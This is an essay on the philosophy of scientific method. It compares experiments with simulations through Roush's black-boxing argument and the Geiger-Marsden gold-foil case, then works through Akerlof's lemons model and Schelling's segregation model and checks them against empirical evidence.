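Wendy Parker had doubted that anyone could hold other things equal in this way. If one researcher heats a gas and the other changes a number in a program, it is hard to see how their interventions could be the "same". Roush replies that the researchers' knowledge has to be equal, not their apparatus. Someone who already knew the answer could write a simulation that matched any experiment, but we would learn nothing about the two methods from that.

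Under these conditions the two researchers do much the same things, such as looking for faults in the set-up and checking it against known results. According to Roush, the important difference is how they deal with what neither of them knows.

### Alpha particles and gold foil

Her main example is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, published in 1909 and 1910. They fired alpha particles, which some radioactive substances give off, at very thin gold foil, and used a screen that flashed wherever a particle hit it. Most went through with little change of direction, but a few bounced almost straight back. Their question was only about the pattern in which gold foil scatters alpha particles.

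By 1910 physicists knew the mass and charge of the electron. They knew that an alpha particle is a helium atom without its electrons, with two units of positive charge and over 7,000 times the mass of an electron. They also knew that atoms are electrically neutral, so a gold atom had to contain enough positive charge to balance its electrons.

This was enough to rule out a collision with a single electron as the cause of the bouncing. When a heavy particle of mass M hits a light one of mass m that is at rest, the largest angle θ by which it can change direction satisfies

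sin θ = m / M.

For an alpha particle and an electron, that is less than a hundredth of a degree.

But physicists did not know the radius of the atom, the number of electrons in it, or where its positive charge was. In J. J. Thomson's model, the leading one at the time, the charge was spread evenly through the whole atom. In the model that Ernest Rutherford published in 1911, it was concentrated in a tiny nucleus. Geiger and Marsden didn't have to choose between these models, because the actual structure of the gold atoms determined how the particles were deflected. The experimenters only had to make sure that the gold caused the deflections.

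Now give a programmer in 1910 a modern computer and the same knowledge. She can write in the charge and speed of the alpha particles and the law of electric repulsion, but she also has to write in a gold atom. Suppose, to keep it simple, that she gives it Z units of positive charge, spread evenly through a ball of radius R that doesn't move, and ignores the electrons. An alpha particle heading straight for the centre will turn back only if its energy E is too small to get there, which means

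E < 3kZe² / R,

where e is the unit of charge and k is the constant in the law of repulsion. With modern values, a fast alpha particle from radium turns back only if R is less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, over 3,000 times smaller than the radius of a gold atom. If she makes the ball as large as the atom, the particle goes straight through. If she makes it as small as a nucleus, the particle comes back. Her result depends on R, and nobody in 1910 knew R.

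The programmer could run the program with many values of R, but Roush points out that Thomson and Rutherford did the equivalent on paper when they worked out what their models implied. Calculations like these show how alpha particles would scatter if atoms had a certain structure, not how they do scatter. She also couldn't leave out the atom and write a rule that reproduces the pattern directly, because she would have to know the pattern first.

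The experiment alone didn't settle that atoms have nuclei. Thomson's model could also explain the bouncing if atoms were extremely small, and nobody had yet measured their radius. Physicists largely ignored Rutherford's paper at first, so he derived and tested further predictions to persuade them. Geiger and Marsden had an advantage over the programmer in finding the pattern, but physicists still needed models to explain it.

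### When the experimenter has the advantage

Roush adopts Guala's term *black-boxing* for what Geiger and Marsden did. It means letting unknown features of a sample produce a result without having to describe those features. She concludes that, other things equal, an experiment is superior to a simulation on a given question when two conditions hold:

1. The answer depends on a feature of the world that is unknown, and researchers don't need to know this feature to be able to tell that the experiment answers the question.
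2. The sample and the target belong to the same kind, and this kind is projectible to the unknown feature, meaning that we can expect its members to share it.

If nothing relevant is unknown, the programmer can write everything that matters into the program, and Roush accepts that the simulation is then just as good as an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John von Neumann, an early advocate of using computers in physics, noted that physicists carried out many difficult experiments merely to find facts that should in principle follow from theory. A simulation could replace these experiments without loss.

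In practice, a simulation can fail even when its programmer knows all the relevant laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, climate programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and replace any process too small for the grid with a simplified formula. Roush avoids this problem by assuming her simulator has unlimited computing power. She also points out that someone can know enough without knowing that they do. An experiment can therefore be a useful check even on a perfectly good simulation.

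Many real cases are mixed. To simulate how a protein folds, researchers calculate the forces on each atom, move the atoms a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeat. They know a great deal about individual atoms but less about the combined forces in a long chain of them in water. When Roush wrote, they tested their assumptions about these forces by checking whether the simulation reproduced experimental measurements, such as the protein's final shape and folding speed. If it did, they also trusted its results for the intermediate shapes, which experimenters couldn't yet follow atom by atom in the faster-folding proteins. An experimenter with a good enough instrument wouldn't need assumptions about the forces, because the protein would fold by itself.

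A simulation that keeps passing such tests may deserve as much trust as an experiment, but only because experiments have confirmed it. Roush therefore describes simulation as always "one step behind". She means that a simulator needs more knowledge than an experimenter to answer the same question, not that the experiment has to come first. Forecasters, for example, simulate tomorrow's weather well although nobody has experimented on the whole atmosphere.

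### Kinds instead of materials

Black-boxing is useful only if the target shares the sample's unknown feature. Geiger and Marsden could apply their result to other gold because all gold atoms have their positive charge arranged in the same way. They couldn't check this directly, since nobody knew the arrangement. They relied on gold being a *natural kind*, a class whose members are alike in many ways that don't depend on how people classify them.

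Roush argues that shared material isn't enough for this. Two gold atoms could contain the same amount of positive charge but have it arranged differently. Similarly, all human livers are made of much the same material, but researchers can't assume they will all respond to a drug the same way. They may have to test a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis, and limit their conclusion to that group.

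Shared material isn't necessary either. A cube whose sides are as long as a pipe is wide won't fit into the pipe, whether the two are made of wood or plastic. Roush also imagines aliens who look human but are made of something else, and who have lived among us for generations without behaving unusually. If a psychologist's random sample included a few of them, the results would still apply to humans.

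A kind can even be artificial, such as a model of tyre. Testers drive on a few tyres of one model and publish how well the tyres grip the road. Drivers can rely on the ratings even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret, because the factory makes every tyre of that model the same way. To simulate the tyre, the testers would have to know the rubber's properties.

One might object that Roush's condition about kinds assumes what an experimenter needs to show. Saying that gold is projectible to the arrangement of charge is nearly the same as saying that we can expect all gold atoms to have the same arrangement. She doesn't explain why some kinds are projectible, and says she doesn't need to. But her condition does identify what experimenters have to know, which is that a class of things is uniform in the relevant way. They can often get evidence of this without knowing how those things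 work. Chemists had good evidence that gold is uniform long before anyone had thought of an atomic nucleus.

### Specimens and how researchers choose them

In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy give a more practical account of how researchers can get such evidence. They define a hypothesis-testing experiment as the controlled study of a *specimen*, a typical instance of the target in the respects the hypothesis is about.

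Their main example is Isaac Newton's work on light in the 1660s. Newton let a narrow beam of sunlight into a room and passed it through a prism, which spread it into a band of colours on a screen. A hole in the screen let a small part of the band through to a second prism. When he turned the first prism, a different part reached the second one, and the spot of light on the far wall moved. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

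Newton had control because he could isolate the beam of sunlight, change one thing at a time and repeat the procedure. Programmers have at least as much control over their programs, but they don't have a specimen of what they are studying. Newton only had to assume that the sunlight at his window was ordinary and that coming through the window hadn't changed its composition, whereas a programmer simulating the beam would have had to decide what sunlight is composed of.

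On this account, how researchers obtain an object is part of the reason for trusting it. Random sampling is the clearest method, since every member of the population has the same chance of selection. Where that isn't possible, researchers should at least avoid picking unusual cases or changing the properties they want to study. These aims can conflict with control. For example, biologists breed laboratory animals to be genetically uniform, which makes them easier to study but less typical. Currie and Levy reply that biologists can measure how far these animals differ from less altered strains, but concede that an experiment provides weaker evidence if control makes the object less typical.

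Currie and Levy use this account to answer Mäki, who counts many experiments as models because a laboratory system represents something outside the laboratory. They think he confuses two meanings of "represent". An economist's equations represent a market in the sense that they are about it, and they can be wrong about it. A person in an opinion poll may be representative of voters but isn't a description of them. This difference is real, but it doesn't undermine Mäki's main point. A pollster can also be wrong that the sample is typical, so both researchers need an argument that what they study resembles the target. Currie and Levy say the pollster will defend the way she chose the sample, and the economist will defend the equations.

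Their account also deals fairly well with Lenski's bacteria. They call the bacteria specimens when the target is wild *E. coli* and a model when the target is large-scale evolution, and they think the inference to wild *E. coli* is firmer. But they allow one object to be a specimen of several kinds, including kinds defined by structure. The bacteria could then be specimens of populations in constant surroundings with rare beneficial mutations, which is how Elena's group described its target. However, nobody drew the bacteria at random from such populations, and it is hard to say what a typical population of this kind would be.

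### Experiments or samples?

The most relevant recent criticism comes from a related dispute over whether experiments are better than observation. Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, count one method as superior to another if it reliably distinguishes between more of the competing hypotheses, a standard they note is similar to Roush's. But they ask what "all else equal" holds equal. If an observer's data are as detailed, plentiful and free from interference as an experimenter's, it isn't clear what the experimenter gains by manipulating anything. If the data are not equally good, that difference explains why one method does better.

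They therefore recommend comparing methods by how clear the signal is, how well researchers understand unwanted influences on the data, and how wide a range of conditions they can study. Nuclear reactors give physicists large numbers of neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything. Far fewer reach the Earth from exploding stars, but reactors also produce a lot of noise. Which source is better depends on what the physicists want to measure, not on the fact that people control the reactor.

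Boyd and Matthiessen accept that randomised trials have an advantage in some fields. When researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, they can expect the groups to be similar even in ways that nobody has thought of. This advantage is greatest where researchers know least about what else might affect the outcome, which fits Roush's view that experiments are valuable because of what we don't know.

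Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, also denies that intervening gives better evidence, other things equal. One of her examples is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. Snow found that infections varied with the water supply, and a household's supplier didn't depend on its social class. According to Mikhalevich, he would have learnt no more by sending contaminated water to random households.

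Another example is less convincing. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recordings in which a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one. Baboons that heard them looked towards the sound for longer than usual, which suggested that they knew the ranks. Mikhalevich says that enough real incidents would have provided equally good evidence, so the recordings were only a convenience. But the recordings let the researchers rule out a fight or an injury, which might also attract attention in a real incident.

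Currie and Levy defend the value of intervention with an argument from the philosopher Samir Okasha. Let h be the hypothesis that all F are G. An experimenter makes some object a into an F, and then checks whether it is G. If it is, the probability of h becomes

P(h | Ga) = P(h) / P(Ga),

where every probability takes it as known that a is F. This can't be lower than P(h). Someone who learns both facts at once has to use

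P(h | Fa & Ga) = P(h) × P(Fa | h) / P(Fa & Ga),

which can be lower than P(h) if Fs would be rare were h true. Mikhalevich answers that an observer can also find an F first and check afterwards whether it is G. She is right, since the calculation depends on what the researcher already knew, not on whether anyone made the object an F.

These criticisms change what Roush's argument supports, but they don't refute it, because it never relied on manipulation. Snow's study met both of her conditions without an experiment in the usual sense. He didn't know about the bacterium that causes cholera and didn't need to, because it infected people regardless. A programmer with the same knowledge would have had to assume how cholera spreads, which was what Snow and his opponents disagreed about. So observers can use black-boxing too, and Roush's argument supports studying samples of the target, whether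 by experiment or by observation.

Mikhalevich would also widen the word "experiment" to cover any study in which researchers deliberately put themselves in a position to isolate a phenomenon and control for other influences. She wants this partly because fields seen as experimental attract prestige and funding. Her definition includes some work with models and simulations, so Roush would have to describe her own comparison differently. But the programmer would still have the problem of choosing a value for R.

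Boyd and Matthiessen have another objection to arguments about what experiments could achieve in principle. They think it is pointless to call a method superior unless somebody could choose it in some practical situation. Nobody can crash two galaxies together, so telling astronomers that they would learn more by doing so doesn't help them.

Roush answers that what researchers can do changes, partly because of their own decisions. Since smallpox was eradicated in 1980, people have regularly proposed destroying the last official stocks of the virus. If governments did so, nobody could use those stocks to answer questions that depend on unknown features of the virus, and simulations couldn't answer them either. This loss may not outweigh the danger of keeping the virus, and the example doesn't help the astronomer with two galaxies, but it does give a practical reason to remember what experiments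 can do.

### Students, traders and villagers

Roush's argument favours experiments in economics less strongly than it first seems to, because her condition about kinds is much harder to meet with people than with gold. The argument seems strong because the players bring with them whatever affects how they bargain.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports a test of how far one well-known result applies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the *ultimatum game* in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries, including groups of foragers, herders and farmers. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second, anonymous player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. The sum was usually worth at least a day's local wages. If both players want only money and each knows this about the other, the second should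 accept any amount above zero, so the first should offer as little as possible.

In industrial societies, where most players had been students, the average offer was typically about 44% of the money. In the fifteen societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all offers, even low ones, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. Henrich's team connected these refusals with a local custom under which accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

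An economist who had used the student average to predict the offers would have been wrong by 18 percentage points for the Machiguenga and 14 for Lamalera. All the players were human, so the materials matched as well as they ever do, but the average offer in one group of people isn't a reliable guide to the average in another. Students were, however, a good guide to whether people care only about their own money. The theory that they do failed in all fifteen societies, as it had with students.

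So whether students and villagers are of one kind depends on the question, as Roush says it should. But the researchers had to run the game in the other societies to learn which of the students' results would carry over. They also found that offers were higher on average where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation beyond the family. Economists could eventually use findings like this to decide which groups to treat as one kind when predicting offers.

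A simulation wouldn't have avoided the mistake, because a programmer who knew only how students play would have made the simulated villagers play like students. When the condition about kinds fails, experimenters lose the advantage of black-boxing, but simulators don't gain an advantage over them. Correcting the mistake took another experiment, with people from the societies being studied.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversal among gamblers in a casino as well as among students. This is good evidence that the two groups are alike in this respect, but not that students would set prices as experienced shopkeepers do.

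Social experiments face a second difficulty that experiments on gold don't. Even if the players come from the right village, the game may not be typical of how they share in daily life. People rarely receive money from a stranger and divide it with someone whose name they will never learn. Henrich's team argued that play often resembled everyday habits. In Lamalera, for example, people have detailed rules for dividing up a whale. But the team knew this because anthropologists had spent a long time observing these communities. In Currie and Levy's terms, a social scientist needs a typical situation as well as typical people, and the usual ways of gaining control, such as keeping players anonymous, make the situation less typical.

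### Do Roush and Parke disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict between Parke and Roush disappears because they address different questions. Parke denies that we can judge a study by whether it is an experiment or a simulation, while Roush compares the two methods on the same question with other things equal. Experiments can be better in that comparison, under her two conditions, even if many actual simulations are better than many actual experiments.

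Parke and Roush also agree about most examples. In Parke's case of the swapped atom, chemists already understood the relevant chemistry, so Roush would expect the calculation to do as well as an experiment. Parke's advice to start from a physical sample when little is known about the target is close to Roush's view.

Parke and Roush do disagree about whether scientists should keep judging studies partly by the labels "experiment" and "simulation". Parke wants them to stop. Roush thinks they may continue if they keep her conditions in mind, and worries that if they stop, they will lose interest in questions that only experiments can answer. Parke's advice is better for someone reading a finished study, who has to find out whether anything important was unknown and whether the sample was of the right kind, and can't learn either from the word "experiment". Roush's argument is more useful to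 someone planning research, because she identifies the questions that a simulation could answer only with an assumption nobody can yet justify.

Roush's comparison also can't show that a simulation is ever better because, in holding other things equal, she assumes that the experimenter can measure whatever the question requires. This assumption removes the main advantage of Keller's simulation, which was that the researchers could measure every organism. In a real laboratory, poor measurements may make the results less reliable than a few well-supported assumptions in a program would, and then the simulation is the better choice.

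## Two economic models worked through and checked against evidence

Roush's programmer could not simulate gold foil without knowing how large the charged part of an atom was. Economic theorists often go ahead without such knowledge, inventing a simple world and working out what would happen in it. Sugden's main cases are two famous examples, George Akerlof's used-car market and Schelling's checkerboard. Both are simple enough to work through by hand, and both are more than fifty years old, so there is evidence to compare them with.

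### A market where nobody buys

A car that has just left the showroom sells for much less than a new one. Akerlof (1970) suggests in *The Market for "Lemons"* that hidden quality is the reason. After driving a car for a while, its owner has a good idea whether it is a lemon, the American term for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price, and people with good cars have less reason to sell.

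In the model, one group of people owns all the cars and a second group might buy them. The quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Measured in money, a car is worth x to its owner and 3x/2 to a buyer, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer.

At a price p of up to 2, owners offer only the cars with a quality below p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so the average car is worth this much to a buyer:

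3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4.

Since that is less than p, nobody buys. Above a price of 2, all the cars are for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. Suppose the price starts at 1.5, which is what an average car from the whole stock is worth to a buyer. Owners keep every car with a quality above 1.5, so the average quality on offer is only 0.75, and a car of that quality is worth about 1.13 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.13, the average falls again, and buyers will pay only 0.84. Each round cuts the price by a quarter, so it never settles above zero.

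Now suppose that owners know no more than buyers. On average a car is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so they can trade at any price in between. If there are 100 cars and the buyers can afford them all, trade creates 50 units of value. Only the owners' knowledge has changed, so within the model the market must collapse because owners know more than buyers.

### Changing the numbers

The complete collapse also depends on Akerlof's choice of numbers. Let quality run evenly from a to b, and let buyers value a car at k times its quality. At a price p between a and b, the average quality on offer is (a + p)/2, so buyers are willing to pay if

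k(a + p)/2 ≥ p.

With Akerlof's k of 3/2, this simplifies to p ≤ 3a. Because his worst car has a quality of 0, no positive price will do. Other numbers give other results:

| Range of quality | Value to a buyer | Who knows the quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.5 × quality | Owners | No trade |
| 0 to 2 | 1.5 × quality | Nobody | All cars can trade, at a price from 1 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 2 | 2.2 × quality | Owners | All cars can trade, at a price from 2 to 2.2 |
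| 1 to 2 | 1.5 × quality | Owners | All cars can trade, at a price from 2 to 2.25 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 1.5 × quality | Owners | No trade above a price of 0.6, so at most 22% of cars sell |

If buyers value cars at more than twice their quality, the gain from trade outweighs the risk of getting a lemon. If quality ranges from 1 to 2, even the worst car is good enough to keep buyers in the market.

The last row is probably the most realistic, since even a wreck has some value as scrap. It also suits Akerlof's purpose better than his own numbers do. As Sugden points out, the original result is too strong to explain why used cars are cheap, because no cars sell at all. With a worst quality of 0.2, some cars sell at a price of 0.6, and their average quality is 0.4, compared with 1.1 for all cars.

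Whether cars trade also depends on how common good ones are. Suppose the share of cars with a quality below x is (x/2)³, so that only one in eight is worse than 1. The average quality on offer at price p is 3p/4, which is worth 9p/8 to a buyer, more than the price. All the cars can again trade, although the worst is still worthless and owners still know more than buyers.

So Akerlof's result requires three conditions besides hidden quality. Owners of good cars must be free to keep them, which they might not be if they were moving abroad. They must have no believable way of proving that a car is good. And the gain from trade must be small compared with the differences in quality. The result depends less on his other simplifications. For example, he assumes that people don't mind risk, to avoid complicated algebra, but buyers who disliked risk would be even more reluctant to buy.

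### Looking for lemons

Akerlof offers little evidence about cars. Sugden notes that Akerlof doesn't show that owners know much more than buyers. He also doesn't show that the used-car market lacks guarantees and other arrangements that he says can overcome the problem.

His most detailed figures are about medical insurance, where it is the customers who have the hidden information. If an insurer raises its price, the healthiest customers are the first to leave, and the average cost of those who remain goes up. Insurers call this *adverse selection*. Akerlof thinks it explains why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance at any price. He cites a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65. The survey also recorded men's average medical spending:

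| | Aged 55 to 64 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | $105 | $70 |
| Uninsured | $66 | $80 |

These figures support the model less than Akerlof suggests. If mainly the least healthy older men had bought insurance, the insured men over 65 should have spent more than the uninsured, but they spent less. Akerlof infers that companies were wary of insuring older people, and he mentions that group insurance through employers selects healthy people. That could explain the figures, but companies that can select healthy customers are less ignorant than the buyers in his model.

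Economists later ran more direct tests. In 1982 Eric Bond looked at pickup trucks in the United States. If owners tend to sell their lemons, trucks bought used should need more repairs than trucks of similar age and mileage that are still with their first owner. Bond found no such difference. In 1993 David Genesove studied wholesale auctions, where car dealers sell some of the vehicles that customers trade in, and found only weak signs that dealers were sending their worse cars there.

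In 2000, Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié applied a similar idea to French car insurance. If drivers know things about their own risk that insurers don't, those who buy more cover should have more accidents than drivers who look the same to the insurer. Chiappori and Salanié found no sign of this among young drivers.

None of these markets had collapsed, though, and hidden information may do the most harm where companies have stopped selling. In 2013 Nathaniel Hendren studied people whom insurers would refuse life, disability or long-term care insurance because of their health. Surveys had asked people how likely they were to experience events such as moving into a nursing home, and Hendren compared their answers with what later happened. The people insurers would refuse knew a good deal about their own risk that an insurer could not observe, enough by his calculations to explain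 why nobody would insure them. Hendren's finding is much closer to Akerlof's result than anything economists have found in the market for pickup trucks.

In a laboratory, experimenters can hide the quality of goods from buyers. In the 1980s Michael Lynch, Ross Miller, Charles Plott and Russell Porter ran markets in which sellers chose whether to supply good units or cheap ones, and buyers could not tell the difference before paying. Sellers often supplied the cheap ones, although both sides could have gained from trading good ones. Enforceable guarantees largely solved the problem. This is good evidence that people respond to hidden quality roughly as the theory predicts. But as with Varian's shops, the experimenters built in the condition that matters most, so the result doesn't show how often real buyers are that badly informed.

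The evidence supports Akerlof's mechanism more than it supports his example. Hidden quality can shrink or close a market, but it may not do much damage in the market for used vehicles, perhaps because buyers can have them inspected.

### One move on the checkerboard

Schelling's model starts with two kinds of coin scattered over a board of 8 by 8 squares, with some squares left empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonally. In the version Sugden describes, from Schelling's 1978 book, a coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. A discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content.

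Here is a possible starting position, with X and O for the two kinds of coin and dots for empty squares:

```
X . X O X . . O
O X O X O X . X
X O . O . O X .
O X O X O . O X
X O . O X O X O
. X O . O X O X
X . X O X O . .
O . O X . X O X
```

The X in the fourth row and fourth column has five neighbours, and only one of them is an X, so it is discontented. Several empty squares are equally near, so suppose it moves to the one diagonally up and to the left, in the third row and third column. Three of its seven neighbours there are X's, so it is now content.

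But its move has made the X in the fifth row and fifth column discontented. That X used to have two X's among its six neighbours, exactly a third, and now has one among five. Each move can make other coins discontented in this way, and the player carries on until no coin is discontented or no discontented coin has anywhere to go.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling reports games that he played by hand on a larger board, with 13 rows and 16 columns. In one game, a coin needed at least half of its neighbours to be of its own kind to stay where it was. On average, the share of a coin's neighbours that were of its own kind rose from about half to about four-fifths, and the share of coins with no unlike neighbours rose from about 10% to 40%. When Schelling moved the coins in a different order from the same start, two-thirds of them ended up with no unlike neighbours.

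When only a third of a coin's neighbours had to be like it, coins ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with more than four when the requirement was half. Schelling called the segregation "slight" at a third and "striking" at a half.

With the same mild demand, he got more segregation when one group was larger than the other. When there were twice as many coins of one kind as of the other, coins in the minority started with about one like neighbour for every two unlike ones and finished with two like neighbours for every unlike one.

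Singh, Vainchtein and Weiss (2009), in *Schelling's Segregation Model*, reran the 8 by 8 game on a computer. Their rule required each coin to have at least three like neighbours, however many neighbours it had in total. With a third of the squares empty, a coin has only about five neighbours on average, so three is more than half. Schelling had also tried requiring three like neighbours regardless of the number of unlike ones, and his coins ended up about as segregated as when he required half their neighbours to be like them.

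In the reruns, the small board usually ended up with two clusters, one for each kind of agent. Boards of 100 by 100 squares ended up with between 22 and 55 clusters, depending on how many squares were empty. Singh and colleagues conclude that the striking segregation Schelling saw is "strictly a small city phenomenon".

That is true if segregation means that each group takes over one large part of the city. But the larger board has about 156 times as many squares, and with a third of them empty, an average cluster there contains over a hundred coins, compared with about twenty on the small board. A resident of the larger city could still live deep inside an area of one colour, but the clusters there were ragged and full of gaps, and only about a tenth of the coins had eight like neighbours. When coins needed four like neighbours, the clusters became compact and the share with eight rose to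 about 40% or more.

### Does almost complete tolerance still segregate a city?

Sugden makes a stronger claim about the checkerboard. He says that segregation emerges at every p below 1, where p is the largest share of unlike neighbours that people will accept. Only people completely indifferent to their neighbours' colour would stay mixed. Brockmann likewise says in the online teaching simulation *T. Schelling plays Go* that a mixed population separates even if tolerance is only slightly below 100%.

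This is wrong for Schelling's rules. Suppose each coin needs just one like neighbour to be content. Any demand above zero and up to one-eighth amounts to this, because no coin has more than eight neighbours. A discontented X then has no X's beside it, so no other X loses a like neighbour when it leaves. On its new square, it adds an unlike neighbour for any O's nearby, but they keep the like neighbours they already had. The move makes no other coin discontented, except in the rare case of an O that had no neighbours, so moves don't spread. On a large random board with equal numbers of each kind and 30% of the squares empty, only about 3% of the coins are discontented at the start, and the board stays mixed after they move.

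Published simulations show that the change comes at much higher demands. Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, ran the model over 12,500 times, on boards up to 320 squares wide with a tenth of the squares empty. When the rule required a fifth of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind, the two kinds stayed mixed. When it required half, large areas of a single kind formed. The switch came at a demand of about 0.275.

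It happens there partly because a coin can only have a whole number of neighbours. A coin with two neighbours of its own kind out of eight meets a requirement of 25%, but not one slightly higher. As the requirement rises past a quarter, the share of coins that fail to meet it at the start jumps from about 6% to 11%.

Each departure also upsets more coins than it would at a lower demand. If one departure makes R others discontented on average, and each of those has the same effect, the average number of moves in the whole chain is

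1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

Rifaki calculates that R is 0.29 at a demand of 0.25 and 0.37 at 0.30, which gives chains averaging about 1.4 and 1.6 moves. To check the formula, Rifaki moved one contented coin on a settled board and counted the moves that followed, repeating this 2,000 times for each demand. The averages were within 15% of the prediction for demands up to 0.325. Most disturbances went no further than the first coin, and a few long chains accounted for most of the rearranging.

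The exact switching point depends on the rules. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compares 54 sets of rules for how agents look for a new place and when they accept it. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) reviews work on another version, and *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) uses neighbourhoods of 24 squares.

| Simulation | Size of neighbourhood | Smallest demand that produces segregation |
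|---|---|---|
| *Combining segregation and integration* | 24 squares | About 0.21 |
| Rifaki | 8 squares | About 0.275 |
| Boke and colleagues, Schelling's own rules | 8 squares | About 0.3 |
| *The statistical physics of Cities* | 8 squares | Above 0.25 |
| Boke and colleagues, rules with one switch to segregation | About 300 squares | Usually 0.35 to 0.5 |

None of these results supports Sugden's claim about almost complete tolerance. Schelling's surprising result still holds, because people who would happily live as a minority can end up in separate areas. But people don't have to be completely indifferent to stay mixed. In most versions of the model, they stay mixed if everyone is content as long as a fifth of their neighbours are like them.

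The claim can also fail at the other extreme, when people accept hardly any unlike neighbours. In *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009) let even contented agents move, provided they would be content in the new place. When few squares were empty, segregation appeared only in a middle range of tolerance. Very tolerant agents stayed mixed because they would accept almost any square, and very intolerant ones did so because no empty square satisfied them, so nobody could move.

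Boke and colleagues found the same failure in 20 of their 54 sets of rules. In some, agents refused to move unless the new place fully satisfied them, and most never found one. In others, agents took any empty square, so everyone kept moving and no cluster lasted. Ten more sets never produced segregation at any level of demand, and in another ten the results depended on how far agents searched.

More tolerance can therefore sometimes mean more segregation. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) describes a mathematical result of this kind for residents arranged in a ring. In the versions that freeze, though, agents stay put because of an odd rule that gives them no benefit from a partial improvement. An agent who wants 80% like neighbours won't move from 40% to 60%. When Boke and colleagues let agents move for any improvement, the freezing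 disappeared, and strong demands led to segregation again.

### What people want from their neighbours

To apply the checkerboard to a real city, we need to know what its residents want. In 1991 William Clark compared Schelling's assumptions with surveys of the racial mix Americans wanted in their neighbourhoods. Black respondents often preferred a roughly even mix, while white respondents usually wanted a clear white majority. The answers didn't follow Schelling's curves exactly, but Clark still concluded that stable mixed neighbourhoods were unlikely.

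Schelling points out that if white residents want at least three-quarters of their neighbours to be white and black residents want at least a third to be black, no mix can satisfy both. This is clear without the checkerboard model, which is most useful where people's wishes are compatible and segregation happens anyway. If many white residents insist on a large majority, their wishes explain much of the segregation directly, and the model's surprising result explains less of it.

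Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare raised a different objection in 2006. The coins are either content or discontented, but in surveys people's liking for a neighbourhood changed gradually with its racial mix. When Bruch and Mare gave simulated residents gradual preferences, they found little segregation and concluded that Schelling's result needed a sharp threshold. In 2009 Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy showed that gradual preferences can segregate a city too. Boke and colleagues' agents also separated when satisfaction rose gradually up to the demanded share. A sharp threshold therefore isn't essential, though the shape of people's preferences does affect how much segregation follows.

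The best-known evidence from real neighbourhoods concerns a related model in Schelling's 1971 paper. In this model, people are either inside a neighbourhood or outside it, rather than placed on a board, and some are more tolerant than others. If the least tolerant white residents leave and black residents replace them, the next least tolerant may leave too, until the whole neighbourhood has changed. Schelling called this *tipping*.

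In 2008, David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for tipping in US census figures for small areas from 1970 to 2000. In each city, they searched for a minority share above which an area's white population dropped abruptly over the following decade. Most cities had such a tipping point, typically between 5% and 20%. The points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes, as one would expect if preferences were partly responsible for tipping.

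This is good evidence that the make-up of neighbourhoods can change suddenly and that white residents' reactions contribute to the change, but not that their preferences were mild. A tipping point of 10% also doesn't show that the average white resident objected to a neighbourhood that was 10% minority, because a few intolerant people may have started the process. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to ask people what they want or watch the choices they make.

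Laboratory versions of the checkerboard can't show how many households want neighbours of their own colour. Benito and colleagues, for example, paid their players for having such neighbours.

Even accurate surveys of preferences would not show how segregation began. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation" in America. Schelling claimed less for his model than this criticism implies. He left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and said individual choice might well be less important than either.

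His 1971 paper also suggests how individual choice could maintain segregation that other causes had created. If a city is already divided and nobody wants to be the only person of their colour in an area, nobody will move first. A law that ends discrimination in housing might then change little for years, even if most residents would be happy in a mixed neighbourhood.

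## Sugden's account of models as credible worlds

Akerlof and Schelling each combine a model with some observations about real life, but neither explains how the model supports a conclusion about real life. Sugden, who has spent much of his career building such models, wrote *Credible worlds* to work out how it could. He thinks theory becomes just a game if theorists never connect their models to the real world, as happened to chess, which was once a model of warfare. He is sure that Akerlof and Schelling were doing more than playing a game.

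Sugden reads Schelling and Akerlof as each making three claims about the world: a regularity R occurs, a set of causes F operates, and F causes R. For Schelling, R is segregation and F is a common wish not to be heavily outnumbered by neighbours of another kind. For Akerlof, R is bad products driving out good ones, and F is that sellers know more than buyers. Each uses informal evidence to show that R occurs and F operates, and relies on his model for the claim that F causes R.

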